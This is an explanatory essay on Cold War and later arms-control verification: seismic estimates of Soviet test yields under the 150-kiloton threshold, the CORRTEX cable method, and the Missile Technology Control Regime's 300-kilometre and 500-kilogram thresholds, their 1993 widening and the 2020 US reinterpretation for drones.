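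To convert magnitude into yield, they need past explosions of known size. The American data came from Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara. The government classified the constants it used, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published their own. Jack Evernden was a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey and Gerald Marsh a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory. For large explosions in Nevada they give

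log Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95

where Y is the yield in kilotons. By this formula, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.70. Small differences in magnitude matter a great deal, because an extra 0.1 raises the estimated yield by a third and an extra 0.25 doubles it.

### Hot rock under Nevada

This formula gives the wrong answer where the ground carries waves differently. Some rocks turn more of an explosion's energy into seismic waves than others, so two equal explosions can have different magnitudes. But the biggest difference between the American and Soviet sites was in the upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust. Nevada is geologically young and active, and the mantle below it is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of passing P waves. Eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had its main test site at Semipalatinsk, is old and stable, and P waves lose little energy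 in the cold rock below it. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal at distant stations if it explodes in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska, where the mantle also transmits waves well. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for Longshot.

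Analysts correct for the effect by subtracting a number, known as the bias, from the magnitude before applying the Nevada formula. The largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk in the years after 1978 had magnitudes of about 6.2. With the constants of Evernden and Marsh, that magnitude gives these yields:

| Correction | Adjusted magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None (the Nevada curve) | 6.20 | 631 kilotons |
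| 0.20 (US government, 1977) | 6.00 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

If the right correction is 0.45, a government that subtracts only 0.2 will estimate about twice the true yield for every test at Semipalatinsk. A lawful 150-kiloton explosion would appear to be about 308 kilotons.

Evernden and Marsh had several ways of estimating the correction without visiting the site. One used Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and so lose little energy to the hot mantle. A single formula therefore relates their size to yield almost anywhere in hard rock. Evernden and Marsh compared the yields calculated from Rayleigh waves with those from P waves for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times as large as the Rayleigh-wave yields. A correction of 0.2 left a clear gap, but 0.35 closed it for the Arctic site at Novaya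 Zemlya and 0.45 closed it for Semipalatinsk.

This comparison may have been flawed, because an explosion can release stress already stored in the rock, as a small earthquake would, and this distorts the Rayleigh waves. Some scientists suspected this had happened at Semipalatinsk, although Evernden and Marsh report that by 1987 most agreed there was no sign of it. They also had an estimate that did not use Rayleigh waves. Hot rock slows P waves as well as weakens them, and Soviet bulletins published P-wave arrival times at a station at Semipalatinsk. Those times implied a correction of 0.45, with a margin of 0.02. A third method, which used the mix of wave frequencies, reportedly gave 0.35, but Evernden and Marsh thought that figure could be off by 0.1. Every method gave a correction well above 0.2.

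Evernden and Marsh also tried a check that used no seismology. The United States had announced the depth of nearly every test but the yield of only a few. American crews usually buried a bomb at about 450 feet multiplied by the cube root of its yield in kilotons, so outsiders could roughly estimate each test's yield from its depth. They compared the first three years of underground testing in each country. With no correction, the Soviet tests clustered around 80 to 112 kilotons, which would have meant that Soviet bombs had first stages of about 100 kilotons. With a correction of 0.35 or more, the Soviet pattern looked much like the American one. This evidence is weaker because it assumes that both countries designed their weapons in similar ways.

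### Testing at exactly 150 kilotons

Even with the right correction, each estimate contains random error. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this means that if a country sets off a 150-kiloton explosion, 95 per cent of the estimates will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half will fall between 118 and 191.

If a country carries out ten tests at exactly 150 kilotons, the treaty limit, and foreign analysts use the right correction, about five will appear to break the limit. This is because random errors push an estimate up as often as down. The chance that none will appear to break it is about one in a thousand. To reduce the chance of an estimate above 150 kilotons to one in 40, the country would have to keep a test to 75 kilotons. The same problem affects any cap on a quantity that can only be estimated, including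 an AI system's score on a test.

In 1974 the negotiators had allowed for a different error. Designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so a device meant to stay just under the limit may go slightly over. The two governments had an understanding, commonly called the "whoops" clause, that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. It excused a small excess in the true yield, but it did not settle how many foreign estimates above 150 kilotons, or how far above, would be evidence of cheating.

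The uncertainty also raised the question of whether a country could hide a larger test in it. The Office of Technology Assessment concedes that the estimate for such a test would not have to be 150 kilotons or lower, only within the range that a lawful test might produce. With a factor of two, that range extends to 300 kilotons, so a single 300-kiloton test would fall inside it half the time. Cheating looks harder than it was if the estimate has to be 150 kilotons or lower. The chance of that is less than one in 40 for one 300-kiloton test and about one in 1,600 for two.

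A cheating government could not rely on random error to hide a violation, because the same test might also be measured at 600 kilotons. Repeated cheating would also be harder to hide, since random errors tend to cancel out over a series of tests. An error in the bias correction does not cancel out, so foreign analysts who subtracted too much would underestimate every test, and a government that knew this could exceed the limit repeatedly. If anything, the American correction was too small.

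The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor of two. According to van der Vink and Paine, both administrations reasoned that sustained testing above the limit would be detected, and that a single concealed test would not bring enough military advantage to matter.

### The charge of "likely violation"

Soon after the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction but recommended one about half as large as the seismic data suggested.

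Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be fairly sure it never underestimated a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh, who give the figure as 0.2, say that the government never gave its reasons. A low correction reduces the risk of missing a violation but increases the risk of reporting one that did not happen. An intelligence agency might reasonably err in that direction, but the government then used the resulting yield estimates to judge whether the Soviet Union had broken a treaty.

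In reports to Congress during the 1980s, the Reagan administration described a number of Soviet tests as a likely violation. The main evidence was that the largest Soviet tests had much higher seismic magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. Differences in geology between the test sites explain most or all of that gap, depending on the correction used.

Geology cannot explain a rise in magnitudes at the same site. In the first two years of the limit, the largest tests at Semipalatinsk reached a magnitude of about 5.8, and later ones reached 6.2. Evernden and Marsh's formula gives a threefold increase in yield, whichever correction one uses. If the early tests were at the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones were about 470 kilotons, and if the later tests were at the limit, the early ones were only about 47 kilotons.

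The Office of Technology Assessment gives reasons to doubt critics' assumption that the early Soviet tests were at the limit. The largest tests at Semipalatinsk had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty took effect, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. In 1987 it also offered to let American scientists measure tests at the site. This would have produced better estimates of its past tests, which a government with a record of large violations would have had good reason to avoid.

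Officials also argued that the uncertainty was itself a danger. Robert Barker, the Defense Department official who led the American side in the testing talks, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, with 95 per cent probability, have a yield as high as 300. This wording made the extreme end of the range sound likely. His better argument was that most Soviet intercontinental missiles by then carried warheads of about 500 kilotons, so an occasional test at 300 to 450 could be useful to their designers.

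In June 1988 a House committee asked the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, William Burns, to explain the finding of likely violation. He replied that the United States thought a violation likely because it could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying. Being unable to confirm compliance is a reason to want better measurements, but it is not evidence of cheating.

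### The replies

Evernden and Marsh estimated that, even with a correction of 0.45, the largest Soviet tests after 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons and ranged from 155 to 195, above the 150-kiloton limit. They acknowledged that each of these tests might have slightly exceeded the limit. But they thought it more likely that the correction should be a little larger or that some detail of the local rock had affected the signals. They also argued that testing at 175 kilotons would give the Soviet Union no technical advantage over testing at 150.

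The Office of Technology Assessment published calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues for the six largest tests at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1986. Using P waves alone, they estimated yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Adding Rayleigh waves where they had them lowered the average to 150. They chose their correction of 0.35 to bring the P waves into line with the surface waves, so their reply depends on the surface waves being reliable, as part of Evernden and Marsh's argument does.

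The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 Soviet tests out of more than 200 that appeared to exceed the limit when analysts used a correction smaller than 0.35. When they applied the same method to American tests, roughly the same number appeared to exceed it, so the Soviet results were no stronger evidence of cheating than the American ones.

Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory also disagreed with the administration. Evernden and Marsh quote a former director of the laboratory as saying that its internal documents found no evidence of Soviet cheating. In February 1987 a Livermore official told the Senate that statistical studies showed the Soviet Union was observing some yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons. These statements are strong evidence because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to make a test ban look easier to verify.

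### Measuring the shock wave with a cable

President Reagan, dissatisfied with seismic estimates, called for new verification terms based on an on-site method called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). It works as follows:

1. A crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the one that will hold the bomb and lowers an electrical cable to below the bomb's depth.
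2. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, which short-circuits at the highest point the wave has reached.
3. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return, which gives the length still intact. It repeats this many times within a few thousandths of a second.
4. Analysts calculate how fast the shock wave is expanding and fit the result to a formula derived from earlier tests. A larger explosion drives the wave outwards faster.

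The formula developed at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory is

R = 6.29 W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

where R is the radius of the shock wave in metres, W the yield in kilotons and t the time since detonation in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the radius is about 15.1 metres for a 150-kiloton explosion and 15.9 metres for one of 200 kilotons. A difference of 50 kilotons is therefore only about 80 centimetres of rock. The crew has to survey the second hole very precisely, at depths of hundreds of metres.

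The Reagan administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 115 and 195 kilotons. That estimate applied to tests above 50 kilotons in types of rock that American scientists already knew. Outside those conditions, CORRTEX could be much less accurate. For one low-yield explosion in loose, dry sediment, the Los Alamos formula gave about 60 per cent of the true yield. A long bomb container can also cause errors, because energy running along it can distort the shock wave. Van der Vink and Paine cite research in which this effect changed the apparent yield by a factor of three or four.

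Seismologists could also do better than a factor of two. Yield estimates from P waves, Rayleigh waves and a third type that travels through the crust have largely independent random errors, so combining the estimates reduces the total error. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, give a combined factor of 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that analysts could already estimate Soviet yields to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and that a few explosions of known size at the Soviet site would reduce this to 1.3, the same accuracy as CORRTEX.

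Its study therefore suggested using CORRTEX to measure those few explosions and relying on seismometers afterwards. The cable method could not detect a secret test, and it required advance notice, information about the rock, and foreign staff and equipment at the site for every test. But it let American scientists measure a Soviet explosion themselves, whereas the 1974 protocol had relied on each country to declare the yields of its own calibration tests.

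### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two governments tried both approaches in the Joint Verification Experiment, which consisted of one test at each country's site with scientists from the other country present. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to see CORRTEX measure an American explosion. Van der Vink and Paine cite a Washington Post report that the CORRTEX cables measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The State Department declared that the test complied, and the American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said its yield was clearly below the threshold. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned.

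The American explanation was sound, since a 140-kiloton explosion measured to within a factor of 1.3 could easily give a reading of 160. But the same reasoning applied to the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations. The result does not prove that seismometers were more accurate than cables, because it came from a single explosion and TASS supplied the favourable figure.

Better evidence for the seismic method came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests at Semipalatinsk. A station in Norway had recorded crustal waves from four of the more recent tests, although the signals were weak at that distance. The yields estimated from those signals all matched the published ones to within a factor of 1.3. However, this was a small sample, and the published yields came from the government under suspicion. The Soviet Union had also given the United States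 the yields of five earlier tests. The United States refused to release those figures or the data from the joint experiment, although the Soviet side had reportedly agreed to publication, so outside scientists could not use them to check the seismic estimates.

### Did officials use the uncertainty for political ends?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. They have good evidence for the Reagan years. The administration kept quoting an uncertainty of a factor of two after better methods were available. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, which seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the idea while criticising seismologists for having no data from inside the country. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Defense Department, wrote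 in 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues, because time spent on a method that was useless for monitoring a complete ban would make it easier to resist demands for one.

Their argument is less convincing about how the dispute began. The panel chose its low correction in 1977, under President Carter, who wanted a complete test ban, and his administration was the first to protest to Moscow. Institutional caution explains that decision better than hostility to arms control. The government also raised the correction several times over the following decade, which it would have had little reason to do if it had only wanted to keep accusing Moscow of violations.

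Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study that their article cites against the administration. The study's advisers included scientists from the weapons laboratories, though they did not necessarily endorse its conclusions. The Livermore findings support the study's view that the Soviet Union was complying.

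The evidence suggests that the uncertainty was real at first, because no American had measured an explosion at the Soviet site, and that officials later found it useful. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

### The 1990 protocol

The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990 that allowed both kinds of measurement. When a country planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure the shock wave on site, as CORRTEX does, and record the explosion at designated seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, the other country could send inspectors to examine the rock around the bomb. Both thresholds were far enough below the treaty's 150-kiloton cap that a country could not avoid inspection by planning a test just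 under the cap.

Soviet testing had already ended when the protocol took effect, so the United States never used its new rights to measure a Soviet weapons test.

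## The Missile Technology Control Regime: 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

On 16 April 1987, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced that they would restrict exports of missiles able to carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres or more. Their arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, is a shared export policy and not a treaty. Each member applies the same guidelines to the same list of equipment through its own laws. The regime has no inspectors or other system for verifying compliance, and its guidelines do not limit the missiles that members build for themselves.

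### Why the suppliers acted

American officials grew worried in the late 1970s because several countries were developing both rockets and nuclear technology. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, names Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India. All five relied on parts and know-how from a few industrial countries. A US government report of 1980 warned that a buyer could acquire missile technology piece by piece through ordinary commercial licences, ostensibly for civilian purposes. In November 1982 President Reagan ordered his officials to tighten these exports and to get other supplier countries to do the same.

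Space launchers were the hardest subject in the talks that followed, because they use almost the same technology as ballistic missiles. The United States needed about 18 months to persuade its partners that controls on missiles would not work without controls on space launchers. The partners also worried that if one country refused a sale, another might take it. The White House (1987) said that a common list of controlled items would prevent this.

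The regime left out manned aircraft, although they can also deliver nuclear bombs. When the regime was launched, an American official explained that missiles were faster and gave less warning. He also said governments had no feasible way to impose similar controls on aircraft, which had been sold internationally for decades in a trade worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

According to FAS's *Fighting Proliferation*, negotiators considered treaty-style verification and rejected it, partly because inspectors who examine a missile closely may learn how to build one. The guidelines, published in the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), leave each export to the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the exporting government. They contain only a strong presumption against exporting such missiles, though Time described the agreement as a promise not to export them.

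### Where the two numbers came from

Speier, one of the American negotiators, explains both figures in *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense*. Five hundred kilograms is the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon. Three hundred kilometres is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where the negotiators thought a nuclear war likely, which Bowen takes to mean mainly the Middle East. The Canadian government also described 300 kilometres as a convenient and achievable figure on which to base export controls, in an explanation quoted in Ozga's *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (1994).

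The 500-kilogram payload figure is based on the weight of a crude nuclear warhead. A country that learns to make a 300-kilogram warhead can put it on a missile that falls below the threshold. A warhead may also be light enough for a missile but too wide to fit, as the Nautilus Institute points out in discussing whether a slim missile-defence interceptor could serve as a nuclear missile. Chemical and biological warheads can weigh far less than 500 kilograms, and members changed the rules for them in 1993.

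### Two categories

The guidelines divide the controlled items into two categories:

- Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, along with major subsystems such as rocket stages, engines, re-entry vehicles and guidance sets. Governments should presume that they will refuse these exports. They may make exceptions on "rare occasions", if the buyer's government gives binding assurances and the seller's government takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. They may not export factories for Category I items at all.
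- Category II covers things with many other uses, such as propellants, structural materials, flight instruments, computers and test equipment. Governments decide on these case by case.

A missile that contains a Category I subsystem generally counts as Category I. Otherwise an exporter could put a powerful engine into a missile of modest overall performance, and the buyer could remove the engine.

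American policy turned this transfer threshold into something closer to a cap for some countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, the United States expects new members, apart from recognised nuclear powers, to give up missiles above the threshold. It made an exception for Ukraine, which kept its Scuds. South Korea promised in 1979 to develop only missiles with a range below 180 kilometres. The United States agreed to raise this limit to 300 kilometres in 2001, when South Korea joined the regime, and to 800 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload in 2012.

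### What a missile could do

The same missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so a seller who quotes a range for a heavy warhead can make a powerful missile look modest. The guidelines therefore ask whether a missile is "capable of" delivering 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres, whatever warhead the seller fits. MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the current list of controlled items, tells governments to take the range-payload trade-off into account and defines both terms:

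- Range is the greatest distance that the design allows with full tanks, on the best trajectory and with no wind. Governments ignore operational restrictions, so a promise to fly only 250 kilometres does not count, and nor does a data link that works only that far.
- Payload is everything that the missile carries or delivers and does not need for flight. For a ballistic missile this includes the explosive, the fuse and any removable decoys and supports.

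China developed the M-11 missile for export in the 1980s. Bowen gives its range as 280 kilometres and some accounts say 290, both below the 300-kilometre threshold. But published estimates commonly give it a payload of about 800 kilograms, above the 500-kilogram threshold, and a launch weight of about 3,800 kilograms.

A rocket's final speed is proportional to the natural logarithm of its launch weight divided by its weight once the fuel has gone. Over short distances, range grows roughly with the square of that speed. If 2,400 kilograms of the M-11's launch weight is fuel, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the effect of a lighter warhead is as follows:

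| | 800 kg payload | 500 kg payload |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at launch | 3,800 kg | 3,500 kg |
| Weight after burning the fuel | 1,400 kg | 1,100 kg |
| Ratio | 2.71 | 3.18 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Range | 280 km | about 375 km |

The lighter missile is 16 per cent faster and flies about 34 per cent farther. On the same assumptions, removing only 75 kilograms of payload would extend the range to 300 kilometres, so any payload between 500 and about 725 kilograms would put the M-11 in Category I. The calculation is rough because it ignores air resistance and the pull of gravity while the engine burns. The amount of fuel matters less, since the range with a 500-kilogram payload would be about 365 kilometres with 2,200 kilograms of fuel and about 390 kilometres with 2,600.

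In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on China for selling M-11 components to Pakistan. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) describes the October 1994 agreement that ended the sanctions, in which China agreed not to export surface-to-surface missiles that the regime controlled. The joint statement defined these missiles by their inherent capability, so China accepted that the M-11's advertised range did not determine whether the regime covered it.

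Iraq had already shown the trade-off in practice. It redesigned the Soviet Scud-B, whose range is also about 280 kilometres, to carry more fuel and a lighter warhead, and the resulting Al-Hussein flew roughly twice as far. The changes made the missile unstable in flight, but the Nautilus Institute found no evidence that this stopped it from reaching its designed range.

### Missiles built just under the threshold

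Exporters learned to design or describe their missiles to fit the rule. Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of its Iskander ballistic missile, with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, just below both numbers. Unlike the M-11, it stays below the threshold when the user changes the warhead, because a lighter one is still under 500 kilograms and a heavier one shortens the range further. But the version that Russia keeps for itself flies about 500 kilometres by most accounts. The export model is below the threshold only if it has less fuel or a weaker engine, because the annex would disregard a range limit set only by software. An outside government would find it hard to tell from a sales brochure which kind of limit the missile has.

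BrahMos, a cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, had an advertised range of 290 kilometres. Its warhead of 200 to 300 kilograms was too light for Category I, but since 1993 members have also controlled missiles with smaller payloads and a range of 300 kilometres. Russia was a member, but India did not join until June 2016. Within a year of India joining, the partners had tested a version with a range of about 450 kilometres. This suggests that the rule limited the advertised range more than engineering did.

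In the late 1990s Britain and France sold the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, an export version of their Storm Shadow cruise missile. The United States objected that it belonged in Category I, but Britain and France went ahead, since no member can veto another's exports. The range of a cruise missile is especially easy to understate, because these missiles usually fly low to avoid radar, which burns far more fuel than flying high. The current annex measures their range on a one-way flight at the most economical speed and height.

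The threshold also covers some weapons that worried its drafters less, such as missile interceptors. Speier noted in 2007 that the American SM-3 interceptor slightly exceeded it, as did Israel's Arrow. Defensive rockets can be converted into offensive missiles, as several countries had done with the Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missile. The Bush administration nevertheless wanted to apply the regime in a way that did not impede missile defence cooperation with allies. Speier feared that exporting large interceptors would encourage other members to make Category I sales of their own.

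### Condor II and other successes

The regime's supporters most often cite Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres that Argentina described as a satellite launcher. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that many West European companies were supplying the project, some from countries that had just announced the regime and others from Sweden and Switzerland, which had not joined. In July 1988 American intelligence revealed that the project aimed to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

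Members concentrated on Condor II at their first policy meeting, in Rome that September, and the project ended in 1990. The project depended on foreign companies, so pressure on suppliers plausibly helped end it. But the regime worked poorly at first, even in Washington, where a Pentagon official complained in January 1989 that he had tried for two years without success to get the Commerce Department to control mixers for rocket propellant.

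Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, lists other successes, including the end of two Brazilian missile programmes, Taiwan's satellite launcher and South Africa's ballistic missile. Several East European states destroyed their Category I missiles, in some cases partly to improve their chances of joining. Spector strongly supports the regime but acknowledges that outside events helped in virtually all these cases. Governments changed, the Soviet Union collapsed, and many countries wanted closer ties with the West. He argues that the regime gave diplomats an agreed standard to press for when these opportunities arose. That is a reasonable claim, but the regime's contribution is impossible to measure separately from these events.

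### Sellers outside the regime

The Soviet Union and China did not take part in the original agreement, although the Soviet Union had dominated the trade in complete missiles. Less than a year after the announcement, it became public that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres. China promised restraint in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, but Spector quotes two former American officials who found that Chinese firms went on supplying missile-related technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. Spector credits the regime with China's decision in 1992 not to transfer the M-11 missile to Pakistan, but this success is doubtful because the United States imposed sanctions over M-11 components the following year.

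North Korea had no reason to follow the guidelines. In 2021 the Arms Control Association reported that North Korea had a reputation as the world's main source of ballistic missile proliferation. Spector adds that secret cooperation between North Korea and Iran has helped both countries' missile programmes, and that export controls can do little to stop it. The regime has no penalties for exporting controlled items. A 1990 American law provides for sanctions, but these work mainly by cutting companies and governments off from American contracts, aid and trade, which North Korea barely had. Refusals by other suppliers may have made North Korean missiles more valuable to buyers, although nobody has shown how large that effect was.

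The spread of missiles gives some support to both sides. Arms Control Association's *Of Missiles and Missile Defenses* counted 32 states with ballistic missiles, of which only 10 had produced or flight-tested any with a range above 1,000 kilometres. Many of the others own old Scuds, which the Soviet Union was exporting before the regime existed. The number with long-range missiles might be small because parts were hard to get, or because most countries did not want such weapons.

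India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea wanted missiles, and all four have deployed ones that fly more than 1,000 kilometres. In 1994 Ozga concluded that the regime could slow the spread of missile technology but could not ultimately prevent a country from developing a missile.

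## How the missile threshold was widened in 1993 and loosened for drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime based its 1987 payload threshold of 500 kilograms on the weight of a crude nuclear warhead. Chemical and biological warheads can weigh far less, so the threshold did not cover some missiles that could deliver them. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had designed such warheads for a variety of missiles, according to Spector.

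MTCR members began revising the guidelines at a meeting in Washington in November 1991 (Dybvik, 1993, *MTCR Targets Biological, Chemical-Capable Missiles*). They agreed on the revision in July 1992 and formally adopted the new text on 7 January 1993, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1993). By then, membership had grown from the original seven to 22.

The members kept the thresholds of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres and added other rules, because lowering the payload figure would not have worked. Richard Boucher, the US State Department's spokesman, said that virtually every rocket or unmanned aircraft could carry some kind of weapon of mass destruction, and that many countries made and exported them. A figure low enough to cover every chemical warhead would have put ordinary battlefield rockets under the strong presumption of denial, and Ozga notes that members regularly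 sold smaller systems to non-members.

### What changed in January 1993

Members rewrote the statement of purpose. The original aim, as Ozga quotes it, was to reduce the risks of nuclear proliferation by controlling exports that helped countries develop unmanned "nuclear-weapon delivery systems". The new text, published by the U.S. Government, covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This affected export decisions, because the first factor officials weigh in each application changed from nuclear proliferation to the proliferation of any weapon of mass destruction. If a listed item could help deliver any of these weapons, the buyer's government also had to promise to use it only for the stated purpose, and not to modify, copy or resell it without consent.

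They also extended the presumption of denial to any listed item and any missile, listed or not, regardless of size, if the exporting government judged "on the basis of all available, persuasive information" that the buyer meant to use the export to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Boucher told reporters that the change "deals with intentions."

The last change added Item 19 to the list of controlled equipment. It required a licence for complete rockets and unmanned aircraft with a range of 300 kilometres or more, whatever their payload. These went into Category II, and officials again had to allow for the trade-off between range and payload.

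Together the changes produced these rules for complete missiles:

| What the missile can do | Before 1993 | Since 1993, ordinary buyer | Since 1993, if the exporter judges that the buyer wants it for weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry 500 kg over 300 km | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial |
| Reach 300 km, but only with a lighter load | Not controlled as a complete missile | Licence, decided case by case | Strong presumption of denial |
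| Not reach 300 km | Not controlled as a complete missile | No control on range alone | Strong presumption of denial |

### Judging the buyer instead of the missile

The intent rule is much harder to design around than a number. An exporter who trims a missile to 290 kilometres and 480 kilograms escapes the 1987 threshold, but the intent rule still covers the missile if the government believes the buyer wants it to deliver nerve gas. The rule also lets governments treat the same missile differently depending on the buyer. Spector argues that once a country has convincingly given up weapons of mass destruction, its missiles no longer pose an immediate WMD problem, although they can still be destabilising in some regions.

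Considering a buyer's intent made export decisions less certain. Two governments with the same engineering drawings should reach roughly the same figure for a missile's range, but judging what a buyer intends requires intelligence that one of them may lack or be unwilling to share. Suppose a country with a suspicious pesticide factory orders rockets that carry 200 kilograms over 150 kilometres. One supplier might refuse because of the factory, while another sells because it sees an army replacing its old artillery. Both can honestly claim to have followed the guidelines, because the exporting government alone decides which information is persuasive. The Arms Control Association describes the new task as more difficult and more subjective than denying a specific capability.

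Members already applied the rules unevenly. Ozga, writing a year after the change, lists inconsistent implementation and vague guidelines among the regime's weaknesses, and notes that it had no collective procedure for responding to violations. By then the United States had used its 1990 sanctions law six times. Japan avoided sanctions in favor of diplomatic talks, and most members said little publicly about the regime. The United States also required end-use guarantees for controlled items sent to every country except Canada, while some other governments assumed that fellow members shared their concerns and needed less scrutiny.

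A practice known as "no undercut" partly makes up for this. If one member refuses to export an item, the others agree to refuse it too, according to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. This stops a buyer from trying one member after another, but only once a member has refused. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The regime's meetings, deliberations and exchanges of information are strictly confidential, according to SIPRI (2022), a Stockholm research institute.

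A decade later, in 2003, members made it compulsory for all of them to extend the intent test in national law to unlisted goods, such as an ordinary pump or machine tool, according to the MTCR's website. The United States had adopted these "catch-all" controls in December 1990 and, in the summer of 1992, urged the other members to follow. At the end of 2002, some countries still had no such law, and others used a different standard of proof, which made joint enforcement harder.

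China had promised to follow the original guidelines, but when a reporter asked whether it would accept the extension, Boucher could not say. In August 2002 China published a control list that closely matched the regime's. An outsider can check a published list of equipment more easily than a promise to judge buyers' intentions strictly.

Governments eventually stopped relying on each exporter's judgment for the buyers that caused the most concern. Spector explains that the UN Security Council used the regime's annex to define the goods banned under its embargoes on North Korea and Iran. The regime's guidelines would have left each transfer to the exporter's discretion, but the Council effectively prohibited them all.

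### Drones as cruise missiles

The regime's equipment list grouped cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones together as unmanned air vehicles. This caused little trouble until armies began using large drones that fly for many hours and land again. Exports of Predators and Reapers, which the American company General Atomics makes, faced the same strong presumption of denial as exports of ballistic missiles, while F-16 fighters did not because the regime does not cover manned aircraft.

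The United States first tried to change the list by consensus, the only way members can change it. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) recounts that the United States presented a paper at the 2017 annual meeting and a formal proposal in March 2018. The proposal would have moved some drones below a set speed into Category II. It included a definition of "cruise missile" and a method for determining a drone's speed, which the list lacked. American officials revised the proposal repeatedly to address other members' objections, but the members never adopted it.

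On 24 July 2020 the United States went ahead alone with a policy of treating "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones that could not exceed 800 kilometres an hour as though they were in Category II. American officials would no longer presume that exports of these drones should be refused. The list did not change, so the drones stayed in Category I for every other member. According to World of Aviation, the administration described the step as a use of national discretion. The guidelines leave each export to the exporting government's judgment, but they provide for Category I exports only on "rare occasions", so using that discretion to reclassify a whole group of aircraft stretched it considerably.

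Speed was a new proxy, meant to separate drones from cruise missiles. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible, argued that many drones met the 1987 definition but "in no way present the kind of nuclear weapon delivery threat" that the regime was meant to prevent. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020), he called the rules "gravely out of date" for such aircraft. The Congressional Research Service notes that faster vehicles are widely regarded as more effective at delivering weapons, and that RAND studies of 2014 and 2018 played down the risk of buyers turning drones into cruise missiles. But it found the speed limit's effect on proliferation unclear, and some observers have warned that drones could spread chemical or biological agents, which a slow aircraft can do perfectly well. The 800-kilometre-an-hour limit therefore fits the regime's 1987 purpose of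 preventing nuclear delivery better than its 1993 purpose, which also covered chemical and biological weapons.

*U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) describes reactions to the change. R. Clarke Cooper, an assistant secretary of state, said the spread of drone technology, particularly by China, made it necessary. The White House complained that the old standard gave countries outside the regime an unfair advantage and left American allies with inferior equipment. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said the decision undermined the regime and would not win back markets that China and Israel already dominated, since buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that the Category I rule did not cover. Senator Bob Menendez feared sales to governments that abuse human rights. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose air strikes had killed civilians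 in Yemen, were among the likely buyers.

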